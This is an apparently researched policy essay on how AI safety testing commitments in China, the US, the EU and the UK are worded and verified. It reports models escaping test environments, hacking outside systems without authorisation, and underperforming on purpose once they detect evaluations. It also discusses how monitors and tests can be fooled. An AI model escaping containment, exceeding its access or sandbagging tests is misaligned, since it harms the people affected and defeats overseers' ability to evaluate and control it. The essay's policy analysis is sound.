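Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control before they began planning tests for it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a governance framework from September 2024, which warned that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. The danger seems less remote since August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the closed environment in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The 2025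 standard includes no test for that ability.

The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), warns that models may carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. It notes that some models have deliberately performed worse after recognising that they were being tested, which casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations. A fixed question bank seems especially vulnerable, because a model that can recognise a typical test question can give the approved answer and behave differently elsewhere.

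DeepSeek took the most concrete step so far on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy on four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost the same as the four compulsory areas in the EU's code, which DeepSeek has not signed. Before it publishes any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas, without the safeguards that protect its online service, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. That is sensible because those safeguards don't come with the weights.

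The policy has no equivalent of the 90% pass rate. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains that DeepSeek instead sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with other companies' models:

- L1 models are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish their weights once they pass the applicable safety assessment.
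- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. Publishing their weights requires further risk analysis and approval from a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if the committee approves and an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

If DeepSeek has an L2 model and a rival publishes the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The July 2023 White House commitments had the same quirk. It is more defensible here, because publishing a model's weights adds less danger when anyone can already download a more capable one. But if several companies used this rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

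Outsiders will have difficulty checking whether DeepSeek follows the policy. The company records the safety margin for L3 models in internal documents, and the committee's members come from its own teams, although it may invite outside experts. Liu doubts that companies will always enforce safety promises they wrote themselves, especially when those promises conflict with their commercial interests.

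## The US arrangements of 2026

In 2026 the US government made two arrangements for checking frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June, relies on a test and a threshold that the government keeps secret. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is public, but most of its wording is so loose that an outsider would struggle to say what would violate it. In December the companies agreed to some dates, which made parts of the accord easier to check.

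### A secret test of hacking ability

In its June order, the White House gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by the deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. The government has not published the framework.

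After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

This threshold is based on what a model can do, so it reflects the danger more directly than the computing thresholds in Biden's order and California's law. But a developer can calculate computing power in advance, whereas under this threshold it has to bring its model to the government to find out whether the model is covered, and may never find out if it doesn't.

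Suppose the process consists of 50 hacking tasks and the threshold is 30. The NSA would know that a model that completes 34 is covered, and so would the developer if the NSA told it. A customer or journalist reading about the model couldn't tell whether it was covered.

Keeping the tasks secret makes sense, because a developer that had them could train its model on them, and they might reveal weaknesses in real software. These reasons don't apply to basic facts about the process, such as how many models the government has examined and which companies supplied them, but the order doesn't require anyone to disclose those either.

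There is therefore little public record of participation, and much of it concerns earlier arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access before release. None of these agreements shows that a particular model has been through the process Trump ordered in June.

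### Thirty days at most

Under the framework, a company can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If a company planned to release the model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin as early as 1 September. If the company had no trusted partners and released the model directly to the public, it is unclear when the government's access could begin.

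Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could hand over its model the day before the banks got it and still meet the wording. The EU's code gives 20 business days as an example of the minimum time testers should normally have. An earlier draft of Trump's order had a 90-day period, according to EY. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases.

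Trump's order covers only hacking. Biden's had also asked for red-team results on biological weapons and self-replication, but under Trump's, a model that could help someone grow a virus isn't covered unless it is also capable at hacking. The order also sets out no consequence for a model that scores alarmingly high on the benchmark. The government gets access and helps choose the trusted partners, but the company doesn't have to delay the release or add a safeguard.

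Evidence about a model can still reach a competent outsider, since the NSA doesn't work for the developer and presumably knows a great deal about hacking. Its review could be more thorough than anything a company publishes. But companies make no promise that their conduct can be checked against. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, so a company that declines to share its model breaks no rule or commitment.

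The framework may not feel entirely voluntary to companies. EY reports that some opponents saw risks for companies that stay out, particularly when national security agencies define which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that knows the government can do this has a reason to cooperate early, though that reason isn't written into the framework and outsiders can't measure how strong it is.

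### The accord's four layers

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models broke out of tests. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, so the title doesn't refer to machines cleverer than people.)

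Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
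3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The part about hacking comes closest to a promise about results. If a model breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, something has plainly gone wrong. But the developer has promised only controls to prevent this, so it could argue that its controls were robust but failed.

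The phrase "as intended" weakens the audit because the company's intentions set the standard. Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch requests that mention any of 20 nerve agents by name. An auditor tries all 20 names, the monitor catches them, and the control is operating as intended. A user who describes a nerve agent without naming it still gets an answer. A red team would probably find that gap within a day, but none of the four layers requires red-teaming.

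The internal team's powers are also vague. The companies promised to "empower" their teams, which could mean letting them halt a training run or merely letting them send the board a memo. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the problem but lacked the power to make executives act.

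### What happened to the 2023 risk areas

In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would conduct internal and external red-teaming, with "significant attention" to five areas. In the accord, they promise monitoring "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats".

| Risk area | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Red-team for help with developing, acquiring or using weapons | Monitor for "biosecurity" and "chemical threats" |
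| Radiological | Included with biological and chemical risks | Not named |
| Cyber | Red-team for help with finding or exploiting weaknesses | Monitor for "cybersecurity", and prevent models from hacking in unintended ways |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Red-team for it | Covered only where a model gets into a system in an unintended way |
| Self-replication | Red-team for it | Not named, though copying itself onto someone else's server would presumably be unintended access |
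| Societal risks, such as bias | Red-team for them | Not named |
| Alignment | Not named | Monitor it |

The accord's list is shorter, and the phrase "areas like" means that its items are only examples. A company that never looked at radiological weapons would have neglected a promise it made in 2023 but wouldn't clearly have broken the accord.

A promise to monitor models is also weaker than a promise to red-team them, because a company could keep it by running the same benchmark every month and searching its logs for suspicious requests, without anyone trying to make the model misbehave. The accord does cover more of a model's life than the 2023 commitment, which applied to "major public releases". Its promise to control models during training also covers unreleased models, such as one of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face.

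Disclosure commitments have weakened the most. In 2023 the companies promised a public report on each significant release, including the results of adversarial testing. Under the accord's four layers, findings go to the company's managers, auditor and board, none of whom has to share them with the public or the government.

Five of the six signatories had also signed the 2023 commitments, which they intended to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. Formally, those five are still committed to publishing the reports they promised in 2023. The sixth, xAI, never signed the earlier text. Amazon and Microsoft signed it but are not among the six.

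### What the December dates make checkable

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The White House then announced five dated commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists. (SpaceX has taken xAI's place on the list of companies. Elon Musk runs both.)

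| Deadline | What each company will do | What the date leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, skills and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, with what access, and when it finishes |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls have to work |
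| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the meeting has to take place |

The deadline for having an auditor took one line of text to set, and it is a real improvement. A company without an auditor will have missed the deadline from 1 January, whereas before December it could always have said that it was still looking for the right one.

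The company has to announce only its roadmap. It could hire an auditor, form a team and write its standards without publishing anything about them, so an outsider would still have to find out whether it had done any of this. The government could ask, and presumably will at the next meeting, but the commitments don't require the government to publish the answers.

Stan observes that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December 2026 with a firm that starts the following summer and reports in 2029. Every model the company released in the meantime could go out before the auditor had reached a conclusion. Even a finished audit needn't stop a release, since the deadlines aren't tied to releases.

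The order of the dates is odd. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards it would presumably audit them against. The board committee should meet by 31 January, the same day the standards are due, so its first meeting may have little to review besides the company's plans. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, so a company that tried to find a date and couldn't would still have kept its commitment.

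### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had given outsiders access before the deadlines were announced. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

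OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. A right of approval allows a company to block an entire report, whereas a right to redact allows it to remove only parts, so readers may still learn that the assessment took place.

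How much this matters depends on what the company may remove from the published report. Suppose an assessor finds that a safety monitor missed 12 of 100 attacks because it reads a model's final answers but not its reasoning. The company has a good case for removing the explanation, because it would help an attacker. If the company could also remove the number of missed attacks, the report would be nearly worthless. The word "narrow" suggests that Anthropic couldn't remove that number, while "confidential information" could cover a lot, depending on how OpenAI's contracts define it.

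Anthropic compared its METR visitors to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair about access, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that depends on future invitations has some reason to be tactful, even if nobody can veto what it writes.

Neither arrangement is called an accord audit. The September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", so METR might well qualify, but the December deadline refers only to an "auditor". A company could need both an auditor and an evaluator, and the White House hasn't made clear whether an evaluator alone is enough.

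### The argument over self-policing

Supporters see the accord as proof that companies will take on duties without a law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more measured. He called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

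Trump's own argument was about expertise. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he told reporters it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and get into these models because they are so complex. That is a reason to be careful about who checks the models, but it is hard to reconcile with an accord that requires each company to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI also suggests that qualified outsiders exist, though not many.

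The supporters' better argument is that a voluntary text can improve quickly. Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the heads of Meta and Anthropic, called the accord a start, and nine weeks later the text included dates. Adding them was an improvement on the 2023 revision, which left the gaps in the testing promise open, though missing dates are the easiest gap to fill.

Critics doubt that the signatories will keep these commitments when doing so becomes expensive. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the signatories and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the risks could be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord leaves room for Congress to write its measures into law. A House discussion draft from June would make third-party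 audits mandatory, according to EY, but for three years it would also override state laws on developing models.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Avani Desai complained in November that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the independent assessments the companies promised, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

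In one of her examples, a developer hires a firm to check controls that the firm helped design. In another, the evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Both reports would come from an outside firm, and nothing in the four layers clearly rules out either one. The EU's code is stricter here because it defines who counts as independent.

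Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships with the developer, published methods and an independent review of their work. She would add accreditation, where appropriate, as a further check. Her article discloses that she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Rules like these would bring her firm customers and might shut out competitors without accreditation, including small research groups that know more about attacking models than about auditing documents.

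Anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord, so Desai's interest is a better reason to be cautious about her remedy than to doubt the gap. Accreditation shows that a firm follows proper procedures, but the firm could still have no one who can jailbreak a model. Desai partly accepts this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything.

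Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, so someone will have to define a proper audit fairly soon. Under the accord, this falls first to the signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Mascellino. The companies that pay for the audits may therefore set the first standard for judging AI auditors.

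## How much detail a testing commitment needs

The table applies the eight questions for judging a testing promise to nine texts. "Fixed" means the text contains an answer that someone outside the company could apply. "Company" means the text covers the question but leaves the final decision to the company. "Silent" means the text doesn't cover the question.

| Text | Which models | Who tests | Which harms | Access and effort | When | What is a failure | What follows | Disclosure |
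|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's principles, 2018 | Company | Company | Silent | Company | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Company | Fixed | Fixed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fixed |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Fixed | Company | Fixed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Company | Fixed |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Company | Fixed | Company | Silent | Fixed | Company | Fixed | Company |
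| China's GB/T 45654, 2025 | Fixed | Company | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Company | Fixed |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Company | Fixed | Company | Fixed | Fixed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Fixed | Company | Fixed | Silent | Fixed | Company | Company | Fixed |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Company | Fixed | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Super Intelligence accord, 2026, with the December dates | Fixed | Fixed | Company | Silent | Company | Company | Fixed | Silent |

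Six of the nine texts fix which models are covered, and six fix which harms matter. Only China's standard fixes how much effort the testing requires or what counts as a failure, and it does so for a set of questions, not an attack. So an outsider can often tell whether a company tested for the right things, but rarely whether it tried hard. The number of "fixed" cells isn't a score, because the marks don't show whether a text is binding, and a fixed answer can still be weak or secret.

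### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a precise requirement a rule and a general one a standard, a different sense of the word from technical standards like China's. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when the law's content is decided. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule because the lawmaker decides in advance what is too fast, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because it leaves that decision to a court afterwards.

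A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the roads first. It is easier to apply, though, because under a standard drivers have to guess what a court would think, and the court has to work it out afresh each time. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that happens often and in similar ways, while standards suit rarer and more varied cases.

A detailed red-teaming protocol saves money only if it covers enough frontier releases before it goes out of date. Suppose a government spends $2 million writing one. Judging each release then costs $20,000 in official and legal time, compared with $200,000 under a general duty to test "adequately". At a saving of $180,000 per release, the protocol pays for itself by the twelfth release, which takes about five months if ten companies each release three models a year. If the protocol is out of date after four months,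 it never pays for itself.

A precise rule can also fail to serve its purpose. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver, another law professor, wanted a rule to have three qualities: transparency (its words have a clear, agreed meaning), accessibility (people can apply it without much trouble) and congruence (it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wants). One of his examples was a ban on flying a commercial aircraft after the age of 60. Everyone knows what it means and an airline can apply it with a birth certificate, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets unfit ones of 50 fly. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident fits the purpose much better, but nobody can be sure whom it covers. A long medical formula might be both clear and accurate, but it would be laborious to apply.

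A rule that outside red-teamers must have 20 business days is easy to check, but that is probably too long for a minor update and too short for a model that can work on one task for a week. A requirement of "adequate time" can fit both cases, but people are likely to argue about what is adequate in each. A formula could set the number of days according to the model's abilities and tools, but the company and the regulator would then argue about the inputs.

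Diver's transparency is close to what makes a promise decidable. But precise wording doesn't give anyone the evidence needed to judge whether the promise was kept. Kaplow's comparison largely assumes that a court or agency will eventually examine what happened, which often doesn't occur with red-teaming.

### When principles suit frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) brought this debate to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They describe a spectrum, with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" near one end and rules such as a duty to evaluate models under a specified protocol near the other. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know what behaviour would best serve the goal. The right point on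 the spectrum can vary between requirements and over time.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first make high-level principles compulsory, with a few rules where these are already possible. Regulators and third parties should closely watch how companies comply, and governments should urgently build their own expertise. The approach should probably become more rule-based later.

They list the assumptions behind this advice and say that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to invent better ones. They also assume that regulators, who have limited expertise and information, are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with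 some uncertainty about what the law requires. The remaining assumption is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, which is why the recommendation includes close oversight.

The assumption about regulators looks the most doubtful. Judging whether a red team tested adequately for biological weapons risks may take as much expertise as writing a rule about it, and the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. An official can check a rule about testing hours by reading a time sheet. A regulator with few experts therefore has a reason to prefer rules about things that are easy to count, even if it sets no rules for the scientific parts of the testing.

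The assumption that safety practices are new is also truer of some practices than others. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model could escape its operator's control, but recording how many hours testers worked and what access they had requires no new research.

Governments can also adopt general principles but leave out the supervision. Schuett and colleagues wanted principles that were mandatory and closely supervised, whereas the 2026 accord has general duties and no public body to oversee them.

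### A detailed pledge without sanctions

The chemical industry tried a voluntary code long before AI companies did. In October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, so it was much longer and more detailed than the White House commitments.

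The codes required companies to take certain actions but didn't set the results they had to achieve. For example, they required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

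*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987, three years before the programme started, to 1996. Membership rose from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

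Some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much each factory would release given its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual releases were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

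Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox were cautious about this result. When they compared each company with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, although that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their models explained little of the variation in emissions, and members may have reported their releases more thoroughly. They were more confident in saying that they had found no sign of members improving faster.

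The comparison with non-members makes it doubtful that the programme reduced emissions. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who read only the members' reports could have credited the programme with real progress. The first checks on the White House commitments had no comparable group or earlier scores.

King and Lenox blamed opportunism. A company could join, enjoy the better reputation and put in little effort, because outsiders found it hard to tell members apart. They contrasted this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees had earlier judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members, who competed less, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it with the power to punish. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are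 independent enough to be fair and know enough to investigate.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But AI companies compete fiercely, and under voluntary texts like the 2026 accord there is no regulator to step in. Though one industry's record can't show for certain what will happen in another, it suggests that a long list of required practices is no substitute for someone checking that companies follow them.

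By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and need clear and impartial evaluation of compliance.

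AI has no equivalent of the emissions data. King and Lenox could check the programme only because the government separately required every large factory to report what it released, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Reports of serious AI incidents might partly substitute for such data, but these incidents are rare, so a company with none may have been lucky rather than careful.

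### The case for loose wording

The best argument for general wording is that models improve quickly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of how long a hacking task models could reliably complete. The length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the length would double 4.8 times in that period at the five-month rate. A test built around a one-hour task would then come into force when models could manage tasks of about 28 hours.

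This is a strong reason to keep the tasks out of a statute, but it applies less to other details. A requirement to name the testers and the version they attacked would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now. Numbers fall in between. Twenty business days is generous for testing a chatbot, but allows only four consecutive attempts if a model needs a week for one task. A regulator can revise such a number faster than a legislature, so it belongs in guidance or an appendix.

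A precise test also gives companies something to train for, as the Chinese market for coaching chatbots to pass tests shows. The usual solution is to publish the subjects, keep the tasks secret, and have testers write new tasks for each model. But then the public can't tell whether a model that passed was given difficult tasks, so an independent reviewer has to see the tasks and be willing to say if they were too easy.

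Some tests are dangerous to publish, which is why the White House commitments let companies withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But a company can publish how many people attacked the model, for how long, and whether they succeeded, and give the method only to a regulator. This protects the public but requires it to trust the regulator, which is easier if the regulator reports how many records it has read.

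Detailed testing would be expensive for small companies. At $200 an hour, 1,500 hours of expert attacks cost $300,000, which is 0.3% of a $100 million training budget but 30% of a $1 million one. Limiting the duty to companies that do very large training runs removes most of this problem. But it also exempts a small company that downloads a powerful open-weight model and strips away its safeguards with a little extra training, even though the modified model might be more dangerous than the original.

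Most of these objections concern the content of the tests. A natural compromise is to specify who does the testing, when, with what access and what evidence is required, but let testers choose their attacks. Testers could then use a new jailbreak the day after someone discovered it, and an inspector could still catch a company that gave testers only three days or tested the wrong version.

But a test's quality depends mostly on its content. OpenAI found with its own cybersecurity tests that less skilled teams can spend longer than skilled ones and find nothing. The compromise also doesn't define failure, so compliance can show that a company ran a test but not that it should have released the model. The basic design is the same as that of Responsible Care, which required certain activities and let companies set their own targets. Outside verification would make the compromise stronger than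 Responsible Care was, but the verifiers would still be measuring effort.

### A clause that answers all eight questions

A sample clause can also include a pass criterion and name the evidence in advance, as Wang and colleagues recommended. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. The company will red-team every general-purpose model that it has trained with more than 10^25 operations.
2. At least ten outside testers from two organisations will attack the model. Each will have at least three years' experience in a relevant field, and neither organisation may have earned more than 10% of its income from the company in the previous year.
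3. They will test for help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and attempts by the model to escape its operator's control.
4. They will have the release version, a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning of both, for at least 20 business days and 1,500 hours of work in total.
5. Testing will end before anyone else outside the company can use the model. It will start again if the company changes the model or its safeguards before release.
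6. Before testing, the testers will write 20 tasks for each harm and lodge them with the regulator. The model fails if any single method of attack gets the release version to complete more than two of the 20 tasks for one harm.
7. After a failure, the company will not release the model until it has fixed the problem and the model has passed a new round of testing on these terms.
8. Five business days before release, the company will give the regulator the testers' contracts, time sheets, attack logs and signed report, and a digital fingerprint of the version they tested. On the day of release it will publish the testers' names, hours and access, and the result for each harm.

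A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. If the company alters the model's files, the code changes.

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a model, Tern, with 4 × 10^25 operations. It schedules testing from 6 September to 1 October 2027 and release for 11 October. Each row below describes a different way Larkfield could break the clause.

| What Larkfield does | Part of the clause it breaks | Document that shows the breach |
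|---|---|---|
| Hires a testing firm that earned 40% of last year's income from Larkfield | 2 | The firm's accounts |
| Stops the testers after 1,100 hours | 4 | The time sheets |
| Retrains Tern on 27 September and doesn't start the testing again | 5 | The fingerprint, which doesn't match the released files |
| Releases Tern after one method completes five of the 20 hacking tasks | 7 | The attack logs and the testers' signed report |
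| Sends its documents on 8 October, one business day before release | 8 | The regulator's record of when they arrived |

Working through an example also exposes drafting mistakes. The list of documents Larkfield must hand over omits the firm's accounts, so the regulator would need to ask for them or add them to the list. The fingerprint proves little unless an inspector can recalculate it from the files on Larkfield's servers. The clause prohibits only outside use, so every Larkfield employee could use Tern for months before testing begins.

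Larkfield could also comply in full with a poor test. It could choose two firms that have the right credentials and hope to be hired again next year. The firms could write extremely hard tasks, such as designing an entirely new virus, and none about growing a known one. They could then spend 1,500 hours trying jailbreaks that every developer blocked a year ago. Tern would complete none of the tasks, and Larkfield would have all the required documents.

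The pass criterion is flawed even if the testers are excellent. It counts each method separately, so Tern would pass even if ten methods each completed a different pair of tasks and together completed all 20. Tern could also pass by chance, since a method that works on a fifth of all such tasks would complete two or fewer out of 20 about 21% of the time.

Better drafting can fix some of these problems. The clause could count all the methods together, and the regulator could reject tasks that are too hard or supply its own. The regulator could also ask for results from the version without safeguards. If that version completes none of the tasks either, the tasks can't show whether the safeguards work. But each fix depends on an official who can recognize a good task, so past a certain point, adding detail to the clause helps less than having more skilled people read the results.

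### What a passed test cannot show

Even a demanding test conducted by honest experts shows only how a model behaved during the test, and models can behave differently elsewhere. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. China's standards committee noted in September 2026 that some had deliberately performed worse after recognising a test.

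If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their attempts. In 200 attempts, they would see one case on average, instead of the ten expected at the true rate, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

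If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, more hours of the same testing wouldn't help, since it would recognise the extra tests too. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare the results with its behaviour after release. The EU's code already requires them to minimise the chance that the model deceives them. But their success is hard to verify, because a model that fooled them completely would produce the same records as a safe model.

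Rost argues that disclosure works for some kinds of secrecy and not others. He compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, starting with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but they are simple enough that a statistician could assess them if the owner had to reveal them. He argues that an overseer could have a frontier model's weights and training logs and still be unable to tell what the model would do.

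His comparison can't prove that more capable models caused the difference. He rated all six cases himself, and, as he points out, the arrangements for the most capable models are also among the weakest in design. His argument is still a useful correction to the idea that visibility is enough. A regulator with every document listed in the sample clause could establish that Larkfield had kept its promise, but the testing might still have been done only for show.

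Some failures also appear only under conditions that a red team may not reproduce. In the incidents of summer 2026 that Narayan described to Parliament, agents worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement before doing things their operators hadn't anticipated. The AI Security Institute, whose work is testing models, was one of the organisations that reported such an incident. A tester who spends an afternoon trying to extract a forbidden answer from a chatbot is unlikely to see such behaviour.

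Compliance still has value. A company that has to run a test is more likely to discover a problem, and a failed test is strong evidence of one, because a model has no obvious reason to appear dangerous when it isn't. But a pass is not equally strong evidence that there is no problem.

### Verification and evidence in the UK

The UK has one of the world's leading public testers of AI, but no law obliges developers to let it test anything. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements and recommends ways to close each one. The gaps include the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release".

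The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee therefore also listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Without those powers, an independent verifier couldn't make a company provide a model before release, or stop the release after finding a serious fault that the company disputes.

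The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This would be a big change, since the American and European texts in the table all leave the company to define failure. The committee proposed combining specific rules with a standard, in Kaplow's sense, that gives developers a general duty to prevent harm.

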